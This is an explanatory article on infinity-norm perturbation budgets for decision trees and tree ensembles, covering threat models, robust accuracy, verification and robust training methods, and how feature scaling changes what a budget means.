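# Infinity-norm perturbation budgets for tree-based classifiers: why they are standard and how their size is chosen

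## Tree ensembles, small input changes and the budget

An infinity-norm perturbation budget limits how far an attacker may move any single feature of an input to change a classifier's prediction. A feature is one of the numbers that describe the input, such as the brightness of a pixel or the amount of a payment. With a budget of 0.05, the attacker may raise or lower every feature by up to 0.05 at the same time. Researchers use these budgets to state how well a classifier withstands deliberate tampering or the worst case of ordinary measurement error.

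Tree-based classifiers are decision trees and ensembles of them, mainly random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Someone profits from a wrong prediction in fraud and malware detection, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) mention in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* among the critical applications of large boosted ensembles.

### How trees and ensembles classify

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests. Each test, or split, compares one feature with a fixed threshold. An input starts at the root and goes left or right at each split until it reaches a leaf, which holds the tree's output. The training algorithm usually chooses splits greedily. At each node, it tries features and thresholds and keeps the pair that best separates the training examples by some score, such as information gain. Some trees combine several features in one split, but Kantchelian,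 Tygar and Joseph (2016) observe in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that ensembles seldom use them, partly because they take a lot of computation to build.

A tree's output is constant within a region of inputs and jumps at the region's edge. If a tree's only threshold for a feature is 0.50, moving that feature from 0.10 to 0.49 has no effect, but moving it another 0.01 may reverse the prediction.

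An ensemble passes the input through all its trees and combines the results. In the usual two-class form each leaf holds a positive or negative number, and the sign of the sum gives the class:

$$F(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x), \qquad g(x)=\operatorname{sign}F(x)$$

Here $T$ is the number of trees, $f_t(x)$ is the value of the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree $t$, $F(x)$ is the score and $g(x)$ is the predicted class. Gradient boosting fits each new tree to the remaining errors of the current sum. A random forest grows its trees separately and takes a majority vote, which is a sum where every leaf has the value plus or minus one. The formula therefore covers both, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*.

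The smallest possible tree has a single split and goes by the name of stump. Three stumps on two features are enough to show most of what matters about budgets:

| Stump | Test | Output below the threshold | Output at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1$ against 0.50 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| B | $x_2$ against 0.44 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| C | $x_2$ against 0.35 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The input (0.40, 0.30) lies below all three thresholds, so its score is −1.0 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −2.3 and the ensemble classifies it as negative.

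An attacker who wants the positive class has to add more than 2.3 to the score. Crossing a threshold upwards adds twice the stump's value: 2.0 for A, 1.6 for B, 1.0 for C. No single stump is enough. The two stumps on $x_2$ are also tied together, because any value that reaches 0.44 has already passed 0.35. That leaves six combinations:

| | $x_1$ below 0.50 | $x_1$ at or above 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
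| $x_2$ below 0.35 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| $x_2$ from 0.35 to just below 0.44 | −1.3 | +0.7 |
| $x_2$ at or above 0.44 | +0.3 | +2.3 |

The attacker can make the score positive in two ways. One is to leave $x_1$ alone and raise $x_2$ by 0.14, which crosses C and B. The other is to raise $x_1$ by 0.10 and $x_2$ by 0.05, which crosses A and C. Crossing only A, the stump with the most weight, leaves the score slightly negative, at −0.3. Which of the two changes is smaller depends on how one measures a change to two features.

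### The threat model and the four norms

An evading input is a changed version $x+\delta$ of an input $x$ that receives a different prediction. Much of the literature calls it an adversarial example. If the attacker may change anything, every classifier that predicts more than one class has evading inputs, because the attacker can replace $x$ with any input that receives a different prediction. Researchers therefore have to specify which changes the attacker may make.

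*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a threat model broadly, as covering the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Goals can be narrow. For example, the operator of a malware detector may worry almost exclusively about malicious programs that pass as benign. Work on tree ensembles tends to place few limits on the attacker's goals or knowledge. Kantchelian and colleagues, for instance, put no limit on what the attacker knows, because they wanted a worst-case figure for the model itself. That leaves capability, so a threat model in the narrower sense specifies which changes the attacker is allowed to make to an input.

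The most common way to state it is to cap the size of $\delta$ at a budget $\epsilon$, written $\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon$. The subscript selects a norm, that is, a rule for turning a list of feature changes into one number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general rule for $d$ features:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lvert\delta_i\rvert^{p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

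Four members of this family appear repeatedly in the work on trees. The last column of the table shows the size of the same change (+0.03 to one feature and −0.04 to another) under each of them.

| Norm | Formula | What a budget of $\epsilon$ permits | Size of (0.03, −0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features with $\delta_i\neq 0$ | changes of any size to at most $\epsilon$ features | 2 |
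| L1 | $\sum_i\lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | changes whose sizes add up to at most $\epsilon$ | 0.07 |
| L2 | $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^{2}}$ | a move of at most $\epsilon$ in a straight line | 0.05 |
| Infinity norm | $\max_i\lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | a change of up to $\epsilon$ in every feature | 0.04 |

(L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling a change does not double its L0 size. The name has stuck.)

The choice of norm affects which features an attacker changes and by how much. An attacker limited by L0 looks for the few features that matter most and changes them as much as necessary. L1 also favours changes to a few features but counts the size of each change, and under L2, spreading small changes across many features uses less of the budget. Under the infinity norm, once one feature has moved by 0.04, all the others can move by 0.04 without using any more of the budget, so the attacker has no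 reason to hold back on any of them. The infinity norm isn't useful for features that can only be 0 or 1, because every possible change has size 1 and the budget either forbids all changes, if it is below 1, or allows all of them.

An infinity-norm budget lets each feature vary independently within an interval around its value, so the reachable inputs form a box. This shape suits trees because each split tests a single feature. Around (0.40, 0.30), a budget of 0.04 gives a box in which $x_1$ runs from 0.36 to 0.44 and $x_2$ from 0.26 to 0.34. None of the three thresholds lies inside the box, so an attacker with that budget cannot change the prediction. Some papers also trim the box. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) rescales all features to run from 0 to 1 and requires the changed input to stay in that range.

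### Minimum distance, robustness and robust accuracy

Papers report robustness through three related quantities, and the names overlap enough to cause real confusion.

The minimum distance belongs to one input and one model. It is the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction:

$$r_p(x)=\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x+\delta)\neq g(x)$$

It includes no budget. If the attacker has to get strictly past a tree's threshold, there is no smallest change that works, only a lower limit that the attacker can approach as closely as desired. Kantchelian and colleagues handle this in their software by adding a margin of 0.0001. In the three-stump example, the attacker moves upwards and the stumps switch at the threshold itself, so landing exactly on 0.50 is enough.

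Robustness of a prediction is a yes-or-no property at a given budget. The prediction for $x$ is robust if

$$g(x+\delta)=g(x)\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon$$

This is the same as saying that the minimum distance exceeds $\epsilon$, so a method that answers the yes-or-no question at any budget can also approximate the minimum distance by binary search. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) call this property stability in *Beyond Robustness* and reserve "robust" for predictions that are also correct. The distinction matters because a classifier that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly stable but useless.

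Robust accuracy brings in the true class $y_i$ of each of $n$ test inputs:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\,g(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon\,\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. Since the permitted changes include no change at all, the classifier must also label the original input correctly. Robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at a budget of zero and cannot rise as the budget grows.

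For the earlier input (0.40, 0.30) and the budget of 0.04, the prediction is negative and robust. Its robustness doesn't depend on the true class, but the input counts towards robust accuracy only if the true class is negative.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) defines "adversarial accuracy" as the share of inputs whose prediction does not change within the budget, whether or not it is correct. This is easy to confuse with robust accuracy, which counts only the correct predictions that do not change. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly, and 800 of those predictions are stable within the budget, along with 70 of the 100 wrong ones. Its adversarial accuracy is 87%, while its robust accuracy is 80%. The difference can matter when comparing models of different accuracy, because stable mistakes raise adversarial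 accuracy and the less accurate model makes more mistakes.

Papers also define minimum distance differently. Andriushchenko and Hein measure the distance to the nearest input that does not receive the true class, so a misclassified input has distance zero. Robust test error (one minus robust accuracy) is then the share of inputs with distance at most $\epsilon$. Kantchelian and colleagues measure the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, even if that answer is wrong, so a misclassified input has a positive distance. The average distance over a test set can therefore differ between two papers for the same model, unless both leave out the misclassified inputs. Carlini and colleagues note that papers vary on whether the original input must be correctly classified.

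*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three definitions of adversarial risk, which compare the new prediction with the old prediction, the true class of the original input, or the true class of the changed input. Only the last comparison guarantees a real mistake, but it is rarely measurable because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes, changed inputs usually come without labels. All three agree when the original prediction is correct and no permitted change alters the true class. The second condition fails if the budget $\epsilon$ is large enough to turn a genuine example of one class into a genuine example of the other, and robust accuracy then penalises a classifier for correctly changing its prediction.

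Finally, a published robust accuracy may be measured by running attacks or bounded by proof. Robust accuracy is defined over infinitely many possible changes, and finding the worst of them is NP-complete for tree ensembles in general, so no known method is fast in all cases. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, separate empirical robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly under a particular set of attacks, from certified robust accuracy, the share for which an algorithm has proved that no attack within the budget can succeed. The true robust accuracy is at least the certified figure and at most the empirical one, since a stronger attack might break more inputs.

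### Why a claim of robustness needs a budget

High test accuracy is a poor guide to how well a tree ensemble withstands small input changes. Kantchelian and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten twos from sixes, then computed the smallest changes that would cause misclassification for a hundred images that every model had classified correctly. Their boosted trees had a test error of 0.25% and their random forest 0.20%, yet both were very easy to evade and were the most brittle models in the comparison under all four norms.

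*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, as highly susceptible to an attack that makes random changes and tracks the model's score. Retraining on attacked examples helped in one case, but how much it helped depended on the budget. The retrained tree ensemble kept an accuracy of 0.32 at a budget of 0.167 and only 0.07 at a budget of 0.3. Calling that model "hardened" without stating the budget would tell the reader very little about its accuracy under attack.

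Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to disprove or trivial to disprove. A usable claim specifies the norm, the budget, the scale of the features and the kind of evidence. Chen and colleagues report 78% verified robust accuracy for an ensemble of 200 robustly trained boosted trees on the MNIST handwritten digits, under infinity-norm changes of at most 0.2. Because they state the budget, readers can dispute whether 0.2 is right for images of digits.

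## Why the largest single-feature change became the standard

The infinity norm became the usual choice for tree-based classifiers for two reasons. The inputs an attacker can reach under it form a box, the same shape as the regions into which a tree divides its inputs, and this simplifies many calculations. Research on image classifiers had also adopted the norm a few years earlier, so there were already methods to use and published results to compare against. Kantchelian and colleagues computed minimum distances under four norms in 2016, but most of the papers that followed concentrated on the infinity norm. Wang and colleagues attribute this focus to the structure of decision trees, though they slightly overstate it by saying that all earlier work on verifying trees considered only infinity-norm changes.

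### Why boxes suit trees

When a split compares feature $x_j$ with a threshold $\eta$ that is more than $\epsilon$ away, no permitted change moves the input across the split. If $\eta$ is closer than that, the attacker can choose the branch, however much the other features change.

Under the other three norms, the features share a single budget. The input (0.40, 0.30) from the three-stump example is 0.10 below the threshold on $x_1$ and 0.05 below the nearer threshold on $x_2$. With an L1 budget of 0.12, an attacker can cross either threshold but not both, because the two changes add up to 0.15. An infinity-norm budget of 0.12 applies to each feature separately, so the attacker can cross both.

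The same reasoning extends from one split to a whole tree. In their paper on verification, Chen and colleagues assign a box to every leaf. The root's box contains all inputs, and each split cuts a box in two along one feature. A leaf's box therefore has one interval per feature, which is unbounded if the path to the leaf never tests that feature. For example, if a tree sends inputs with $x_1\ge 0.50$ to the right, and the next split sends those with $x_2\ge 0.35$ to the right again, the rightmost leaf's box contains every input with $x_1\ge 0.50$ and $x_2\ge 0.35$.

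An attacker can reach a leaf if the leaf's box overlaps the box around the input. Two boxes overlap exactly when their intervals overlap on every feature, so one can check the features one at a time. If the leaf's interval on feature $j$ runs from $l_j$ to $r_j$, the distance from the input to the leaf is

$$\max_j\ \max(l_j-x_j,\ x_j-r_j,\ 0)$$

The inner maximum is the gap on one feature, and it is zero if the input lies in the interval. For the far-right leaf, the gaps from (0.40, 0.30) are 0.10 and 0.05, so the distance is 0.10. The minimum distance for the tree is the smallest distance to any leaf with a different class. Chen and colleagues compute it in time proportional to the number of nodes.

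For a single tree, though, the infinity norm has little advantage. Wang and colleagues use the same procedure for the other norms and only change how they combine the gaps, for example by adding them for L1. The infinity norm's box shape matters more when several trees test the same features.

An input to an ensemble lands in one leaf of every tree. A combination of leaves can occur only if all their boxes share a point, and the attacker can use it only if some shared point also lies in the box around the input. If every two boxes in a collection overlap, some point lies in all of them, so it is enough to check the boxes in pairs. Checking pairs is not enough for the other norms. In the L1 example above, the regions $x_1\ge 0.50$ and $x_2\ge 0.35$ overlap, and each contains points within the budget of 0.12, but no point within the budget lies in both.

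Chen and colleagues use this property to turn verification into a graph search. They discard every leaf that the attacker cannot reach, link any two remaining leaves whose boxes overlap, and look for sets of mutually linked leaves with one leaf from each tree. The attacker can bring about each such combination, and the sum of its leaf values is the resulting score.

### Training trees with the box in mind

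The box also gives a simple way to choose more robust splits. An ordinary training algorithm scores a split by how well it separates the unmodified training examples. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen and colleagues instead score it by how well it separates the examples after an attacker has moved each one within its box.

For a threshold $\eta$ on feature $j$, only examples with $x_j$ within $\epsilon$ of $\eta$ can change sides. They form the ambiguity set. The robust score of the split is the lowest ordinary score $S$ that the attacker can cause by sending the examples in the ambiguity set left or right:

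$$RS(j,\eta)=\min_{\text{assignments of the ambiguity set}} S(\text{left},\text{right})$$

The training algorithm then picks the feature and threshold with the highest robust score. At a budget of zero, this is ordinary training.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with ten points in a plane. A horizontal split classifies eight of them correctly, for an accuracy of 0.8, but it passes through the boxes around all ten points, so an attacker can put every point on the wrong side and reduce the accuracy to 0. A vertical split has an accuracy of only 0.7 but keeps it under any change of the same size. Robust training therefore selects the vertical split, while ordinary training selects the horizontal one for its higher initial accuracy.

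Computing the robust score exactly is usually too slow. An ambiguity set of 20 examples has more than a million possible assignments, and the algorithm needs a score for every candidate threshold of every feature at every node. Chen and colleagues therefore use two approximations, one for single trees scored by information gain and one for boosting.

Information gain falls as the shares of the two classes that go left get closer together. The approximation assigns the ambiguous examples to make these shares as close as possible. Suppose a node holds ten examples of each class. Six of class 0 and two of class 1 certainly go left, while two of class 0 and three of class 1 are ambiguous. The attacker's best choice is to send the ambiguous examples of class 0 right and those of class 1 left, which gives shares of 0.6 and 0.5. The computation needed to choose a split this way grows with the square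 of the number of examples at the node.

That is too slow for boosting on large datasets, so the boosting version scores only four assignments and keeps the lowest score. The table shows the four assignments for a threshold of 0.50, a budget of 0.10 and four training examples with feature values 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.80. The ambiguity set consists of the examples at 0.45 and 0.55.

| Assignment | Examples on the left | Examples on the right |
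|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.30, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.80 |
| All ambiguous examples go right | 0.30 | 0.45, 0.55, 0.80 |
| All ambiguous examples go left | 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Ambiguous examples swap sides | 0.30, 0.55 | 0.45, 0.80 |

With one ambiguous example on each side, these four cases cover every possibility. With three ambiguous examples there are eight cases, and the algorithm may never try the true worst case. The approximation can therefore rate a split as more robust than it is, and Andriushchenko and Hein object that it has no guarantee.

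Robust training still worked well in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, though the loss of accuracy varied. They tested it on telling handwritten twos from sixes, with 1,000 boosted trees, and computed the exact minimum distance to misclassification for correctly classified inputs. Robust training raised the average distance from 0.064 to 0.315, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 99.7%. On cod-rna, a dataset of RNA sequences with eight features, the average rose only from 0.034 to 0.054, and accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%.

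### The exact worst case for stumps

For ensembles of stumps, no approximation is necessary. Andriushchenko and Hein showed in 2019 how to compute the exact worst case under an infinity-norm budget. Let $y$ be the true class, +1 or −1, so that $yF(x)$ is positive when the classification is correct. Let $S_k$ be the set of stumps that test feature $k$. Then

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} yF(x+\delta)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\ \min_{\lvert\delta_k\rvert\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{s\in S_k} y f_s(x_k+\delta_k)$$

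The left side is one search over all features together, and the right side is $d$ separate searches over one feature each. They are equal because each stump tests only one feature and changing one feature doesn't limit how far the attacker can change the others. If the result is positive, the prediction is correct and no change within the budget can alter it.

Each one-feature search is short because the combined output of the stumps on a feature changes only at their thresholds. The algorithm starts at the lowest value the attacker can reach and moves up through the thresholds within the interval, adding each stump's change in output and tracking the worst total so far. The slowest step is sorting the thresholds, so an ensemble of $T$ stumps takes $O(T\log T)$ time per input. For a thousand stumps, that is on the order of ten thousand steps.

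In the three-stump example the original prediction is negative, so the attacker wants the highest score within reach. Stump A tests $x_1$ and the other two test $x_2$:

| Budget | Range of $x_1$ | Highest output of A | Range of $x_2$ | Highest output of B and C | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.32 to 0.48 | −1.0 | 0.22 to 0.38 | −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3 | −1.3 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 to 0.50 | +1.0 | 0.20 to 0.40 | −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3 | +0.7 |

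With a budget of 0.08, the attacker can cross only stump C's threshold of 0.35, so the score stays negative and the prediction is safe. With a budget of 0.10, the attacker can also reach stump A's threshold, and the prediction changes.

The method also gives the minimum distance. The highest reachable score can change only when the budget reaches another threshold, which here happens at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.14. Trying these budgets in increasing order gives a highest score of −1.3 at 0.05 and +0.7 at 0.10, so the minimum distance is 0.10. Andriushchenko and Hein compute the minimum distance this way for any stump ensemble in $O(T^2\log T)$ time.

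They also used the exact calculation to train stumps. On a small breast-cancer dataset with a budget of 0.3, ordinary boosted stumps had a robust test error of 98.5%. Training against the exact worst case cut this to 10.9%, while ordinary test error rose from 2.9% to 5.1%.

### Why larger trees are harder

A tree with more than one split can test several features, and its output may depend on them jointly, so the calculation can no longer be done one feature at a time. Andriushchenko and Hein instead compute a bound by finding the worst reachable leaf in each tree separately and adding up the results, as though the attacker could make a different change for each tree. A prediction that holds under this bound is robust, but one that doesn't may still be robust.

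The bound can be too pessimistic because the separate changes may be incompatible. Suppose $x_1$ is 0.40, the budget is 0.10, and the attacker wants a higher score. One tree adds 1 to the score only if $x_1$ is at least 0.45, and another adds 1 only if $x_1$ is below 0.35. The bound includes both increases, though no value of $x_1$ produces both.

The gap between the bound and the exact robust test error depends on the model. For twos against sixes and a budget of 0.3, ordinarily trained trees had an exact error of 89.6% and a bound of 100%. Trees trained to do well on the bound had an exact error of 3.8% and a bound of 4.1%. The bound is therefore more informative about models trained with it than about an existing model being audited.

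Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the exact problem is NP-complete whatever distance is used. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known algorithm always finds one quickly. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, into a tree ensemble.

A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", where each letter stands for a variable that is true or false. The task is to find values that make every clause true. Kantchelian and colleagues represent each variable by a feature, which counts as true if it is above 0.5, and each clause by a small tree. The example clause is false only when $a$ is false, $b$ is true and $c$ is false, so only one path through its tree corresponds to a false clause. If there are $m$ clauses, the leaf at the end of that path has the value $-m$, and all other leaves have +1.

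The trees' total score is $m$ if every clause is true, and at most $(m-1)-m=-1$ if any is false. An input with a positive score therefore exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so an algorithm that could always find such an input quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The proof doesn't use distance, because finding any input with a positive score is already hard. A small infinity-norm budget doesn't remove the difficulty, because if the starting input is 0.5 on every feature, any box around it, however small, contains inputs for every combination of true and false.

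The difficulty depends on having both many trees and many features. In the paper on verification, Chen and colleagues show that exact verification of $T$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features takes time of order

$$\min\{\,n^{T},\ (2Tn)^{d}\,\}$$

For 100 trees with 16 leaves and only two features, the second expression is about ten million, which a computer can handle. For images with 784 pixels, both expressions are far too large to compute. For such models they instead compute a guaranteed lower limit on the minimum distance. This took 12.6 seconds per image on their 200-tree MNIST ensemble, compared with about ten minutes for the exact method of Kantchelian and colleagues.

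The infinity norm has its clearest computational advantage with stump ensembles, because Wang and colleagues proved that exact evaluation of these ensembles is NP-complete under norms such as L1 and L2.

### What came from image classification

The infinity-norm budget was already familiar from work on neural networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy justified it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) by the precision of the data. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits and so discard differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range. They argued that a classifier should not change its answer when every pixel changes by less than the camera or file format can register. The infinity norm expresses this condition because it limits the change to each feature separately.

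They also used the norm to explain why tiny changes can have large effects. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction that most helps the attack changes the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of features and $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.1 and an infinity-norm budget of 0.01, the score changes by 0.784.

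This led to a fast attack on neural networks. It computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to each pixel, then moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that increases the error. The attack does not work against trees because their gradient is zero almost everywhere, so there is no direction to follow.

Researchers on trees could, however, take over the threat model and the general form of robust training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote that form as

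$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

$\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters, $L$ is its error, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes. The attacker picks the change that makes the error largest, and training picks the parameters that keep this worst error small. Andriushchenko and Hein apply the same formula to trees. The robust split of Chen and colleagues has the same structure, but with the maximum and minimum swapped because the goal is to maximise the split score.

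The formula works with any set $\mathcal{S}$, but Mądry and colleagues chose the infinity-norm box because recent work had treated it as a natural way to describe small changes to images. They called broader notions of visual similarity an important direction for future research, so they did not regard the box as a full account of what people can see.

Researchers working on trees kept the infinity-norm box and had less reason to discuss what it represented. Chen and colleagues note in their verification paper that the norm is widely used in recent studies. Andriushchenko and Hein say that their methods mainly suit tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a measurement, but that they used images mainly so they could compare their methods with published ones. Research on robust neural networks had no established tabular datasets for such comparisons.

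An infinity-norm budget also assumes that features can vary independently, which is true of image pixels but often not of table columns. Kantchelian and colleagues chose handwritten digits partly for this reason, since each pixel is its own feature. In a table of bank customers, one column may hold the number of payments, another their total and a third their average. The box of allowed changes around such a row contains combinations of values that no set of payments could produce.

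The argument from visual similarity does not obviously apply to a table of features such as blood pressure or rainfall. The argument from precision applies better, because these features are also measured with some error. But the size of that error differs from column to column, and it limits how far a value is likely to be off by accident rather than how far a deliberate attacker could change it.

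### Whether the box describes real attackers

Ease of computation is not evidence that the limit matches how real attackers behave. A fraudster may be able to change one field of an application completely and another not at all, and some changes may take more money or effort than others. Some researchers found the limit artificial even for images. Mądry and colleagues had invited others to attack their MNIST network without changing any pixel by more than 0.3. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) argues that this rule constrains the attacker unrealistically and greatly weakens attacks designed for other measures of change. Wang and colleagues likewise consider robustness under the infinity norm alone insufficient in practice and recommend L0 when an attacker can change only a few features.

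One argument for the infinity-norm box is that when two research groups use the same data, scaling and budget, readers can compare their models without first agreeing on what a fraudster can do. That is useful for research on training methods, but a model that ranks first under the box may not rank first against a particular attacker.

A better reply is that a box contains many smaller sets of changes. If no change in the box alters a prediction, then none of the following can alter it either:

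- changes to only some of the features
- changes in only one direction
- changes that keep related columns consistent
- changes with an L1 or L2 size of at most $\epsilon$.

The first three hold as long as no feature moves by more than $\epsilon$. The last holds because the largest single change is never greater than the L2 size, which is never greater than the L1 size. A proof of robustness over the box therefore covers many kinds of attackers, including some that nobody has described exactly.

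A failure under the box does not show that the real attacker can succeed. In the three-stump example, an attacker with a budget of 0.10 succeeds by moving both features. If the real attacker cannot touch $x_1$, raising $x_2$ by 0.10 leaves the score at −1.3 and the prediction holds, but robust accuracy under the box still counts this input as a failure. Robust accuracy is therefore a conservative estimate for an attacker whose changes all fit inside the box, and training against the full box may reduce accuracy to resist changes that will never occur.

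The reply also does not apply to changes that fall outside the box. The same prediction is provably robust at a budget of 0.08, but an attacker who can raise $x_2$ by 0.20 succeeds without changing $x_1$. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) found in experiments on ordinarily trained models that none of the evading inputs from L1 attacks lay inside the infinity-norm box, and none of those from infinity-norm attacks lay inside the L1 set.

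Guarantees can be just as hard to transfer. The same paper tested neural networks against L2 changes after they had been trained to be provably robust under the infinity norm on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The proven upper limit on robust test error was above 99%, although attacks succeeded on few inputs. The networks may well have resisted most L2 changes, but the available proofs could not show it. Part of the problem is that, with 784 features, the largest L2 ball that fits inside the box has a radius of only $\epsilon$, while the box's corners lie at an L2 distance of $28\epsilon$ from its centre.

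The box can also be fitted more closely to an attacker. Chen and colleagues point out that each feature can have its own budget, $\epsilon_1$ to $\epsilon_d$. A feature that the attacker cannot change gets a budget of zero. The overlap test, the ambiguity set and the exact calculation for stumps still work, because they need only one interval per feature. A proof of robustness over such a box covers a real attacker if each feature's budget is at least as large as the biggest change that attacker could make to that feature.

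## Scaling the features so that one budget means something

A single budget makes sense for all features only if they share a scale. A table of loan applicants might hold age in years, income in euros and the share of payments made late. In those units, a budget of 0.05 lets an attacker change the age by 18 days, the income by five cents and the share of late payments by five percentage points. The first two changes are negligible, but the third could decide the application.

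### What rescaling changes and what it leaves alone

Rescaling hardly affects an ordinary decision tree. *Compare the effect of different scalers on data with outliers*, a page in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, names tree-based models as a notable exception to the need for features on comparable scales. A tree's training algorithm sorts a feature's values and looks for the best place to divide them, so only their order matters. Dividing every income by 1,000 shrinks the thresholds by the same factor, and each applicant reaches the same leaf as before.

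A logarithm also preserves the order of the values, so the tree divides the training examples in the same way. It can still change which branch a new input takes, because many algorithms place the threshold midway between two neighbouring training values. Between incomes of 10,000 and 40,000, the midpoint is 25,000 on the original scale but 20,000 on a logarithmic one. A new applicant with an income of 22,000 is below the first threshold but above the second.

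Robustness at a fixed budget depends on how the features are scaled. Suppose a tree splits at an income of 50,000 euros and an applicant earns 48,000. With income measured in euros, the distance to the threshold is 2,000, and a budget of 0.05 is far too small to reach it. If incomes from 0 to 1,000,000 euros are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the distance is 0.002, and the same budget is more than enough to cross the threshold. The tree and its predictions are the same in both cases.

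The scale also affects robust training, because with a positive budget it can change which examples are in the ambiguity set and which split the algorithm selects. Chen and colleagues normalise all features to the range from 0 to 1 and say that the resulting shift in thresholds does not affect performance, which is true of ordinary training but not necessarily of robust training.

### Four ways to scale an income

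Min-max scaling is the usual choice in this literature. It replaces each value $x_j$ of feature $j$ with

$$x'_j=\frac{x_j-\min_j}{\max_j-\min_j}$$

where $\min_j$ and $\max_j$ are the smallest and largest values of the feature in the data. A budget of $\epsilon$ then permits a change of $\epsilon$ times the full range.

In an invented column of 1,000 incomes, the values run from 0 to 1,000,000 and 95% are below 100,000. After min-max scaling, a budget of 0.05 permits a change of up to 50,000 in either direction. An applicant who earns 30,000 can appear to earn any amount from 0 to 80,000, a range that includes about 90% of the applicants in the column.

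The table compares min-max scaling with three alternatives. Standard-deviation scaling subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which is about 40,000 here. Logarithmic scaling adds one to the income, because zero has no logarithm, then takes the logarithm and applies min-max scaling. Quantile scaling replaces each income with the share of applicants who earn no more than that.

| Scaling | What a budget of 0.05 permits | Reach from 30,000 | Reach from 100,000 |
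|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 5% of the full range | 0 to 80,000 | 50,000 to 150,000 |
| Standard deviation | 5% of a standard deviation | 28,000 to 32,000 | 98,000 to 102,000 |
| Logarithmic | roughly halving or doubling | 15,000 to 60,000 | 50,000 to 200,000 |
| Quantile | five percentage points in rank | 27,000 to 33,000 | 80,000 to 1,000,000 |

Logarithmic scaling suits changes that grow with the value, such as an applicant overstating income by a certain percentage. Quantile scaling is harder to interpret as a limit on an attacker. The same budget permits a change of 3,000 near the middle of this column but 900,000 near the top, because few incomes fall in that upper range. Quantile scaling also sets every value beyond the range of the data to 0 or 1, according to scikit-learn's documentation, so an attacker who can reach 1,000,000 can claim any higher income without using more of the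 budget.

The four scalings also differ in how much a single outlier affects them. Suppose the highest earner leaves the data and the next highest income is 200,000. Under min-max scaling, the change that a budget of 0.05 permits falls from 50,000 to 10,000 for everyone. Under standard-deviation scaling, it falls from about 2,000 to 1,300. Under logarithmic scaling, the permitted factor falls only from 2.0 to 1.8, and under quantile scaling, the limits around an income of 30,000 barely change.

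Real datasets contain more extreme cases. In scikit-learn's California housing dataset, average occupancy is mostly between 0 and 6 people per household but exceeds 1,200 in a few blocks of houses. Min-max scaling squeezes the ordinary blocks into the range from 0 to 0.005. A budget of 0.05 then permits a change of about 60 people, ten times the ordinary range. If a robust training algorithm considers a split at three people, every ordinary block is in the ambiguity set, so the algorithm gains little by splitting on occupancy, even if nobody could falsify it.

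Standard-deviation scaling doesn't solve the problem, because it puts most blocks between −0.2 and 0.2 for occupancy but between −2 and 4 for median income. A budget of 0.2 then spans half the ordinary range of occupancy but a thirtieth of the range of income. For such data, it is better to subtract the median and divide by the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Most values of both features then lie between −2 and 3, because a few outliers barely affect those percentiles.

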